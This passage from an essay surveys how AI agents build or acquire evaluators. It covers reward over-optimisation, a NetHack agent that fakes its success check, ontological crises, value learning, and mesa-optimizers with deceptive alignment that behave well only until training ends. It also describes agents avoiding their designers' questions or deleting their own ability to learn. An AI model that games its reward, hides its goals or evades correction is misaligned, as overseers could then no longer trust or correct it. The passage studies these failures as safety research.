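Either of two conditions rules this out. The first is that the model's error is at most ε for *every* plan. The regret of a single choice is then at most 2ε, by the same reasoning as for Tětek and colleagues' misaligned agent. The second is that designers limit how far the new policy moves from the data. If no plan may become more than ten times as common as it is in the log, the model's average error under the new policy is at most 0.01. The agent then loses at most 0.02 compared with the best policy that obeys the same limit, though that policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

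Developers of language models often use a softer limit, a penalty that grows as the new policy's outputs become less typical of the old policy, with its strength set by a coefficient β. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's old probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how this policy performs when the reward model puts some outputs in the wrong order. They assume that the true quality of the old policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their formula gives the following average quality for three reward models, two of which reverse the order of half the outputs and have the same average error.

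| Reward model | No optimisation | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 5 | 1/β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the worse half | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the better half | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly, even if it misjudges most others. Its errors on bad outputs hardly matter because the optimised policy stops producing such outputs, but its errors on good outputs first slow the policy's improvement and then undo it.

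Reward models tend to be weakest at comparing strong responses. Zhang and colleagues tested *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with the reference judge on 66.2% of comparisons between weaker responses but only 40.3% between stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. Adding criteria that distinguish very good responses from each other raised agreement on the stronger responses to between 46% and 49%. In the health domain, it also raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to as much as 34.4%. In longer training runs, performance still declined eventually, but much later.

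According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, took reward models that had worked for the policies trained alongside them and used them to train new policies from scratch. It demonstrated failures in both small and continuous-control environments. An agent that kept its promise score but replaced its idea generator would risk the same failure.

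### Rewarding a means as an end

An agent can easily mistake a promise score for a reward and value promising ideas for their own sake, rather than for the correct results they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

Their three-state example can be applied to the research agent using invented numbers. The agent waits 100 days on average for a promising idea. It gets a reward of −1 for the day it spends on the idea and 100 the next day, when it turns the idea into a result. Then it waits again. Over a cycle of 102 days, its reward averages about 0.97 a day. Now suppose that a learned reward gives the agent 5, instead of −1, for each day it has a promising idea in hand. Under the learned reward, finishing ideas averages about 1.03 a day, but never finishing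 an idea averages 5. The agent therefore holds on to its idea, and its true reward is −1 a day, the lowest possible under any policy.

The bonus of 5 is much smaller than the reward of 100, but the agent can collect the bonus every day. Marklund and colleagues expect problems where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and where useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion unintentionally. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they consider what will probably happen next, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what the clips show. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state, up to a constant. This function would work very well as a critic but can be disastrous when used as a reward.

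### Over-optimisation in recent experiments

*Over-optimisation*, shown in the last row of the table above, occurs when the score an agent trains on keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in learned reward models in 2023, and newer methods have not eliminated it.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a cheap language model's rubric-based grades as the reward. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one from another company graded answers to separate test questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues point out that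 a fixed bias in one judge cannot make its score fall while the other's rises, though they concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes.

They also tried hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. At best, this reduced the fall in scores on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. It barely changed the peak scores, so its main benefit came late in training.

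Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on a small test set dropped from 50% at step 15 of training to 33% at step 45, while the reward it trained on rose. By the end, on 320 held-out examples, training had turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers had also grown by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

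An imperfect reward model does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so optimising for it is harmless. The form of the feedback also matters. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only an expert model's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps every time the researchers retrained it. One that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust.

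That paper suggests that an agent or its overseers could check repeatedly during training whether the reward model's scores correlate positively with the expert's on the policy's *current* outputs. As long as they do, true quality should keep improving, under some simplifying assumptions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline in true quality. Both approaches limit how much an agent relies on its evaluator, but neither makes the evaluator safe to optimise without limit.

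### Motif and misalignment by composition

The reward model was at fault in these experiments, but an older experiment shows that an added evaluator can also do damage by being helpful. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to train agents for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a large dungeon full of monsters. The game displays short messages about events, such as a door opening. Llama 2 chose the preferred message from each of many pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. The agent then trained on a weighted sum of the learned reward and the game's own.

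Agents trained only on the learned reward reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed more monsters and survived longer.

In the hardest task, the game gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed near another monster without attacking. Monsters look like other creatures to a hallucinating character in NetHack, so eventually one looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding it. Klissarov and colleagues discovered this by inspecting the agent's behavior, since the success rate alone looked like real progress.

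An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not discover the trick. The trick also disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping the meaning almost the same. With the new wording, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. Someone reading both versions would have had little chance of predicting which one would lead to cheating.

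Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards each lead to aligned behaviour when an agent optimises them separately but to misaligned behaviour when it optimises them together. The name may overstate the combination's role, because the success check was faulty from the start. The researchers explain that the learned reward gave the agent new abilities that let it exploit the game's reward. An agent without those abilities would have passed any test of the game's reward because it was too weak to find the flaw.

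This makes the problem hard to fix with a different combination rule. Tie-breaking would put the game's reward first, but the agent earns that reward in full for a hallucinated oracle, so the rule would still favor the trick. Correcting the check works better. When Klissarov and colleagues counted only successes without hallucination, the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often.

Later researchers seem to have adopted the method more than they heeded the warning. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, still added two rewards together but trained the reward model on the agent's own experience while it played. Their system matched Motif's performance on NetHack tasks with rare rewards, without needing a collection of recorded games. Training this way also brings the setup closer to an agent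 that builds its own evaluator, since the agent's behaviour now affects what its reward model learns from.

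## New evaluators for cases the original goal does not cover

Every rule for combining two scores requires a score from u1, as do the theorems. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, u1 gives a number to every possible history, including histories that contain things nobody had thought of at launch.

Real designers can only write an objective in the concepts they have. Suppose the research agent also proves mathematical theorems, and its u1 counts a result as correct when human reviewers have worked through it and found no errors. Two years later, the agent can produce proofs billions of lines long. A simple program can verify them, but nobody could read one in a lifetime. Each year, it can release either 10 results with readable proofs or 30 with unreadable ones.

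It is unclear whether the unreadable proofs have held up under checking. If u1 is a program, it will return some number for them, perhaps 0 because no reviewer filed a report. But nobody had considered such proofs, so that number only reflects how someone happened to write the code. The agent needs a new way to score them before it can sensibly compare the two plans.

### Ontological crises

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states in its model of the world. When an agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined in the old terms may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms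 are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes what the agent might then do. Programmers want a system to make diamond, so they reward it for carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in its world model. Later the system adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which the tool finds no carbon. If the system is 99.9% confident in the new model, it still has a 0.1% credence in worlds where carbon atoms are fundamental. Every plan scores zero under the new model, so the system chooses its plans based only on those unlikely worlds, even though its goal has not changed.

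Defining the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate the signal, as Omohundro's robot could manipulate its register of wins.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

De Blanc proposed a procedure for translating the goal instead. It builds a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. To score a new state, the agent averages the utilities of the corresponding old states, weighted by their probabilities under φ.

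The procedure applies to models with a finite number of states. Each model gives the probabilities of the next state after each action, and of what the agent will observe in each state. The procedure also builds a second map from old states to new ones, and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
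2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

It does the same in the other direction and also compares what the two models predict the agent will observe. The best pair of maps has the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

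In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map the procedure found. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

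| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is that the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc's search program settled on different maps from different starting points, and this result came from the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he does not claim to have solved the general problem.

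A further difficulty is that the map depends only on how well the models predict each other, which may have little to do with value. In the last row, the middle square gets a utility of 0.5 because it behaves about equally like two of the old squares, though nobody decided that standing there is half as good. An unreadable proof behaves like a correct result in that nobody refutes it, but like an abandoned one in that no mathematician learns from it. De Blanc's procedure would give it some mixture of their utilities, and the research agent would act on that.

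In Hibbard's work on model-based utility functions, designers write the goal as a set of *specifications*, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. A goal might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with text, pictures and recordings to help the agent recognise John Smith. Hibbard's agent can go back to this original description each time its model changes, whereas de Blanc's translates the goal from its previous model.

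The specifications may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. They may also match several things. For example, the research agent's specification, "holds up under checking", could match review by people or verification by a program. Hibbard accepts that matches may change as the agent learns, and leaves the matching to recognition algorithms he does not describe in detail. Such an algorithm would in effect be an evaluator, because a new match can change what the agent pursues even when the text of its utility function stays the same.

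### Agreement with the old objective

A natural safety requirement is that a new evaluator must never contradict u1. A *conservative extension* of u1 is an evaluator that gives the same score as u1 wherever u1 gives one, and adds scores for cases that u1 does not cover. (Logicians use the term for a theory that adds new vocabulary without proving anything new in the old one.)

The research agent has at least two simple candidates for a new evaluator. A verification score counts any result that a person or a program has verified, while a readability score counts only results that people can follow.

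| Case | u1 | Verification score | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result, readable proof | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect result, readable argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified result, unreadable proof | None | 1 | 0 |
| A year's work: 10 readable results | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A year's work: 30 unreadable results | None | 30 | 0 |

The verification score and the readability score are both conservative extensions, but they differ as much as possible on every unreadable proof. An agent with the readability score releases only proofs that people can read, while an agent with the verification score releases none of those.

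Conservative extensions can disagree about new cases whenever the original objective leaves cases open. If v is a conservative extension with scores between 0 and 1, replacing its score for each new case with 1 − v gives another conservative extension that ranks the new cases in the opposite order. No test on the old cases can distinguish the two, so perfect agreement on those cases guarantees nothing about the new ones. Preferring the simpler extension does not settle the choice in the example, because both are simple.

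The new cases can also dominate the agent's behaviour even if there are very few. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a world with finitely many states, which people score between 0 and 1. The paper calls an agent's value function *catastrophic* if the expected human score falls to the lowest possible level as the agent becomes better at optimising. If people's scores are not all the same and none is 1, some catastrophic function matches them in every state but one.

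In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the 0 for a setting that makes two trains crash. The agent's function gives the first three settings the same scores but gives the crash 1.0. If people had scored only the first three settings, this function would be a conservative extension of their scores. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong score like this would be enough to make the agent choose a crash.

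The crash ranks first because its score can exceed the best score people gave. If people gave some settings a perfect 1, the crash could at most tie with them, and Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function would then usually have to misscore those settings too. This suggests scoring every new case below the best old one as a partial safeguard. De Blanc's procedure nearly does this, because it averages old utilities, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. But the safeguard fails if the best old options stop being available, and it prevents the agent from rating a discovery above everything its designers knew about.

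### Designs that expect to learn values

Designers could instead plan for such cases from the start by building an agent like the one Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011). That agent shifts weight among candidate utility functions as it learns. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, it scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to those functions if that future came about. The agent can then treat a new evaluator as evidence about a goal it already had.

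However, the evidence has to cover the right questions. In the research agent's records, every correct result also had a readable proof, so the agent cannot tell from them which property mattered. Soares suggests that a safe value learner would notice such gaps and ask its operators about them. But the agent may not know which gaps matter. He imagines a system that learns from examples of happy people. It asks its programmers about wind patterns for a week and about elevation for another, and asks whether the people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

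The agent may also prefer not to ask its designers. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed this with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The research agent can have the same problem. Suppose it gives the verification score and the readability score each a 50% chance of being correct, and can ask its designers before planning the year's work. If it doesn't ask, it releases 30 unreadable results, which it values at 0.5 × 30 = 15. If it asks, it will follow the answer.

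| How the agent values the future | Asks | Does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present 50–50 mixture | 12.5 | 15 |
| By the probabilities it will have then, with either answer equally likely | 20 | 15 |
| By the probabilities it will have then, when it expects the answer "readable only" | 10 | 15 |

In the first row, the agent makes the same kind of judgement that led the realistic agent to protect u1. If the answer is "readable only", it will release 10 readable results, which its present mixture values at 10, less than the 15 it could have had. It therefore has a reason to freeze its values. In the second row, the agent no longer makes this mistake, and it asks. In the third row, it uses the corrected method but can predict the answer, so it avoids the question to keep the easier goal possible. If it expected the answer "verification is enough", it would even give up some utility to ask.

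Armstrong proposes a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*, under which no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give each utility function. An agent certain of hearing "readable only" must then already believe it, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. This condition is still too weak. Suppose the agent doesn't know which kind of result is harder to produce, and expects to hear that only the harder kind counts. Its average probabilities stay at 50–50, but it would still rather not listen. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

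Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed this into two properties in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it learns on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. The research agent could do the same by choosing its reviewers.

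Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

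An uninfluenceable learning process would solve the problem, but it needs a fact for the agent to discover. The designers may never have thought about unreadable proofs, so there may be no such fact, and they may form their opinion partly from what the agent shows them. Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. For instance, the agent could try to work out what the designers would have said if it had not influenced them. Even then, they might not have given a definite answer about proofs they had never seen.

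Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to be able to rewrite themselves, and such an agent may also remove its ability to learn. Soares describes a system that gives high ratings to outcomes full of cheap machines imitating happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower those ratings, so it may delete the part of itself that learns from data. Protecting sections of code might not stop a system that can model and modify itself, so Soares wants a design that gives such deletions a low rating even when the system could make them.

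### Whether acquiring a value can be rational

If neither u1 nor the designers determine how to score unreadable proofs, the agent might still come to value readability for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this for good reasons. Their arguments are about people, so applying them to the research agent is an inference.

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values I already have, I have only worked out what I was already committed to. If it does not, it came to me by accident or from outside, so I did not change myself. Someone who joins a gym because they already value health is in the first situation, which Callard calls *self-cultivation*.

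She answers that the later self can set the standard. In *aspiration*, a person works towards a value they only partly grasp, as someone might take a music class to learn to appreciate music. Their efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the person they are trying to become. She compares this to rebuilding a boat at sea. The sailors can never leave the boat to work on it from outside, but they can still turn a rowboat into something quite different.

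On this view, the research agent could study what mathematicians gain from understanding a proof and gradually come to value it. But an agent that learned to care only about verification could also look back and judge its efforts a success, so the later self's standard does not help the agent choose between the two values. Callard's aspirants get help from teachers and mentors who already hold the value. Mathematicians could mentor the agent on readability, but no one has the experience to mentor it on a completely new kind of case. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, also objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them.

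L. A. Paul's problem comes earlier, when someone decides whether to change at all. In her account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is *epistemically* transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and *personally* transformative if it changes someone's core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives tasting durian for the first time as an example of the first kind. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is both. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot assign a value to an experience they cannot imagine, and they don't know whether to use their current preferences or those they will have as a parent. Standard decision theory cannot recommend a choice without these values. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if their aim is to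 find out what the new life is like.

Critics reply that the missing values are often available. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It seems rational to look. Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the preferences of their past, present and future selves, using evidence about how others changed. Paul objects that this treats one's future self as a third party. She also holds that people making such personal choices should assign the values themselves rather than take them from others.

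The research agent may avoid the first part of Paul's problem by running a copy with the new evaluator and seeing what the copy does, but it cannot avoid the second part. A copy with the verification score would approve of its 30 unreadable results, and a copy with the readability score would approve of its 10 readable ones. Reports from satisfied successors are therefore weaker evidence than reports about the box, where everyone agrees that the experience was good. If the agent gave its successors' satisfaction enough weight, as Pettigrew's method could allow, it would have a reason to create successors that are easy to satisfy, much like the hedonistic agent.

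Benson-Tilsen (2025), writing as tsvibt in *Ah Motiva 2*, is more concerned with which values survive new discoveries than with whether new values are rational. A mind has to be able to refer to something in order to value it, and that thing may turn out to be quite different from what the mind first thought. He also describes *process values*, which concern how to make decisions. For example, someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle even questions that nobody has thought of yet. But a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology loses control to whoever can.

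The research agent's u1 includes a process value, which is review by people. As unreadable proofs become a larger share of the agent's work, reviewers can check less of it, and control passes to any evaluator that can score the new proofs. The verification score could come to determine almost everything without overruling a reviewer. Benson-Tilsen's argument explains how this would happen, but an evaluator can come to be used in new cases because it is easy to apply there, whether or not it evaluates them well.

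*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the goal-preservation argument to reflection. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will correct its mistaken beliefs, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it will have no reason to correct the preference. People who reflect on their values also judge them by the values they already have, which is why they don't end up trying to spread their genes as widely as possible, although evolution selected them for doing so. On this view, reflection extends the values an agent already has, so an agent with the wrong preferences will not reason its way to better ones. This is close to the first half of Callard's dilemma.

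For the unreadable proofs, however, the agent's existing preferences do not determine the extension, since both scores fit u1 equally well. The choice would depend on something else in the agent, such as a preference for simple rules, or on the order in which it learned things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of sensitivity. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day at age five, six or seven, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. Similarly, a research agent that had studied how mathematicians learn from proofs before it produced its first unreadable one might adopt the readability score, while an otherwise identical agent that produced the proof first might adopt the verification score.

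## Evaluators that arise through meta-learning

The research agent had to decide how to score unreadable proofs, but an evaluator can also appear without anyone deciding to add it. Suppose the agent trains a thousand assistants, keeps the hundred whose results hold up most often, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. After many rounds, the surviving assistants may contain a component that separates good ideas from bad ones, because assistants that have one find more correct results. The research agent did not design this component and may not know it exists.

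### Two loops

Researchers call this kind of training *meta-learning*. In the inner loop, a learner adjusts its policy to score well by its own evaluator. In the outer loop, a slower process adjusts the evaluator by comparing outcomes across whole lifetimes. Let r be the evaluator, θ its adjustable parameters, and F the *outer objective*, which measures how well a lifetime went, for example by counting correct results.

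Inner loop: change the policy to raise r, with θ fixed

Outer loop: change θ to raise the expected F of a learner that trains on r

F plays no part in the inner loop, and r affects the outer loop only through the behaviour it produces. If two evaluators lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they score the same on F, so the outer loop doesn't favour the one that resembles F more closely. This is a weaker constraint than the one on a conservative extension of u1, which had to agree with u1 on the old cases. An inner evaluator can disagree with F even in training situations, as long as it leads to actions that F rates highly there.

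*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training AI agents as selection that depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. Developers often train agents in a sandbox, where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, so the action that completes the task earns a reward every time. Selection would therefore favor an assistant that always went ahead over one whose evaluator sometimes made it hold back for a good reason.

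Theorem 16 gives no protection here because it covers changes whose effects an agent foresees and judges by u1, and the research agent has checked only how its assistants behave in training.

### Evaluators shaped by evolution

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built both loops into a simulated world of plants, carnivores, walls and trees that offer shelter. Each agent has two small neural networks. The *action network* picks its moves and learns during its life. The *evaluation network* rates how good the agent's current situation is. Its weights stay fixed for life, and the agent's offspring inherit them, so only evolution can change them. The learning signal is the change in the rating from one step to the next:

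r = E(now) − E(one step ago).

The agent becomes more likely to repeat a move that raised the rating and less likely to repeat one that lowered it. The change in rating has the form of a potential-based bonus with γ = 1. But this bonus is the learner's entire reward, so there is no task reward whose best policy the shaping theorem could preserve.

*Learning and evolution* explains why such a network might be useful. An animal's senses provide a lot of information, but it shows only indirectly how well the animal is doing at any moment. Evolution may be able to turn this information into signals the animal can learn from.

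In Ackley and Littman's experiments, populations that combined learning with evolution significantly outlived the others, but the paper gave no measures of variation and too few details to repeat the work exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each design. They also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of the networks. A trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps. The table gives the average length of a trial.

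| Design | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | Not tested |

Adding evolution to learning extended survival by 61 steps for the neural agents and 128 for the rule lists. It is unclear how much of the gain came from better evaluators, because agents also inherit the starting weights of their action networks. The learners without inheritance presumably followed evaluation networks with random weights, yet they outlived agents that did not learn. Neural agents with evolution alone did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The cap of 2,000 steps may have left evolution too little time to have much effect.

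### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

Evolution favours survival, but the evaluation network's ratings of situations need not match how much those situations help the agent survive. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave a general reason for this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separated the fitness a designer cares about from the reward a learner trains on, and searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness. In one of their grid worlds, food and water are in different places, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Fitness counts only the time the agent spends without hunger, but the best reward functions also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty.

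A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. An agent stands between a plate of food and a tap, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness and makes it thirsty again, while a drink adds nothing. The agent looks only one step ahead. If its reward equals fitness, every action earns 0 when it is thirsty, so it has no reason to drink. If each drink also earns a reward of 0.5, the agent drinks when it is thirsty, eats when it isn't, and gets a meal every second step. An agent that planned two steps ahead would do this without the extra reward.

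Now suppose the food is three steps from the tap. Drinking, walking to the food, eating and walking back takes eight steps and earns a reward of 1.5, or about 0.19 a step. Drinking over and over earns 0.5 a step, so the agent stays at the tap and never eats. This time, planning further ahead does not help.

Marklund and colleagues described the same confusion of means and ends as an accident of reward learning. Here the confusion serves the outer loop's objective, because the extra reward makes up for the learner's short foresight. Even a perfect outer loop would select an evaluator that differs from its own objective. The best evaluator depends on the learner's weaknesses and its environment, either of which may change after training.

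### Learned rewards and learned learning rules

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2020) used gradients in the outer loop instead of evolution's slow random variation. They calculated how a small change to a reward network would affect the task reward a learner collects over its lifetime of many episodes. Each new learner started with a random policy and trained only on the network's output.

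The network had access to the learner's history, so it could reward exploration early in the learner's life and reliable behaviour later. In one task, two objects swapped their values every 250 episodes. The learned reward made the learner's policy less settled shortly before each swap, which helped it adapt. The same reward would presumably unsettle a learner at the wrong moments if the swaps came on a different schedule. Unlike the curiosity bonuses that have proofs, this kind of reward has no guarantee about the best policy.

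The learned reward also worked for learners whose actions had different effects from those in training, because it scored what a learner achieved rather than the actions it took. A developer could therefore transfer it to a new agent, along with any assumptions built into it from the old tasks.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the outer loop shapes the learning rule itself. The agent outputs a policy and several sets of predictions. Some of these have a fixed meaning, such as the value of each action, but others are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second network, the *meta-network*, processes the agent's recent experience and sets targets for the policy and the predictions. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

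The resulting rule outperformed existing human-designed rules on the 57 Atari games used to discover it, and it also did well on benchmarks not used in its discovery. The researchers found that the unlabelled predictions often changed sharply before important events, such as large rewards. These predictions influenced learning because the meta-network used them to set later targets.

These predictions may work much like a critic, but they are harder to check. An overseer can compare a critic's predictions with later rewards, but if nobody has specified what a number predicts, no observation can show that it is wrong. The overseer can test only whether agents that use the rule do well, and the outer loop already selected the rule on that basis.

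### The argument for inner misalignment

In all these systems, researchers set aside a place for the evaluator and knew where to find it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that ordinary training could produce an evaluator without such a place. Training searches for a model that does well by a *base objective*. That model might itself search through possible plans and rank them by an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. They expect varied tasks to favour search, because a compact search procedure can handle situations for which a model could not store separate responses.

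Nothing in training compares the two objectives directly. In one of their examples, the base objective is to reduce the dust in a room, but a cleaning robot learns the objective of increasing the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor serves both objectives, but when the robot finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil, which serves only its own objective.

A more worrying possibility is *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a model has a mesa-objective that concerns the distant future, and it understands that training will change this objective if it behaves badly. It then has a reason to behave well until training ends. This is the goal-preservation argument applied to an evaluator that nobody chose. If a model reasoned this way, its good behaviour in training would be poor evidence about its objective.

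Experiments have shown agents learning the wrong target. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through each level instead. Brown and Young (2026) studied what determines which target an agent learns in their paper *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If so, developers may be able to predict some of these errors.

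### Whether there is an objective to find

An agent that runs to the right may have learned a habit rather than an objective, with no component that scores one outcome against another. Critics of the argument for inner misalignment say that a trained network may be a large collection of such habits. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in terms of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence a model's actions and may become active only in certain contexts. One example is a pattern that makes an agent grab trash whenever it appears near the centre of view. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. On this view, a model need not have a single objective that an overseer could locate and compare with the base objective.

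The objection is a good one against the assumption that every trained model has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues claim less than that, since their definition covers only models that search, and they leave open how often training produces such models. Developers can also test for the dangerous behaviour without first determining how a model is built. If a model chooses whatever it expects a grader to approve, its choices should change when its beliefs about the grader change, whether those choices come from one component or many habits.

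Such a test has to change something that is relevant to one candidate objective but not to the others. Watching the model in ordinary conditions is not enough, because any fixed behaviour is optimal for some utility function.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test of this kind. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker's inner evaluator, if it has one, is an estimate of the outer evaluator. This estimate fits the training conditions better than a habit of running right because it adapts when the grading changes. More varied training may therefore not remove it, since a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward.

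The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what a grader prefers. They did not put the preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test. They started with harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to build a list in a single expression or with a loop.

Early versions of the test described only one authority and did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let R be the share of programs that use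 style f. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(users want f),

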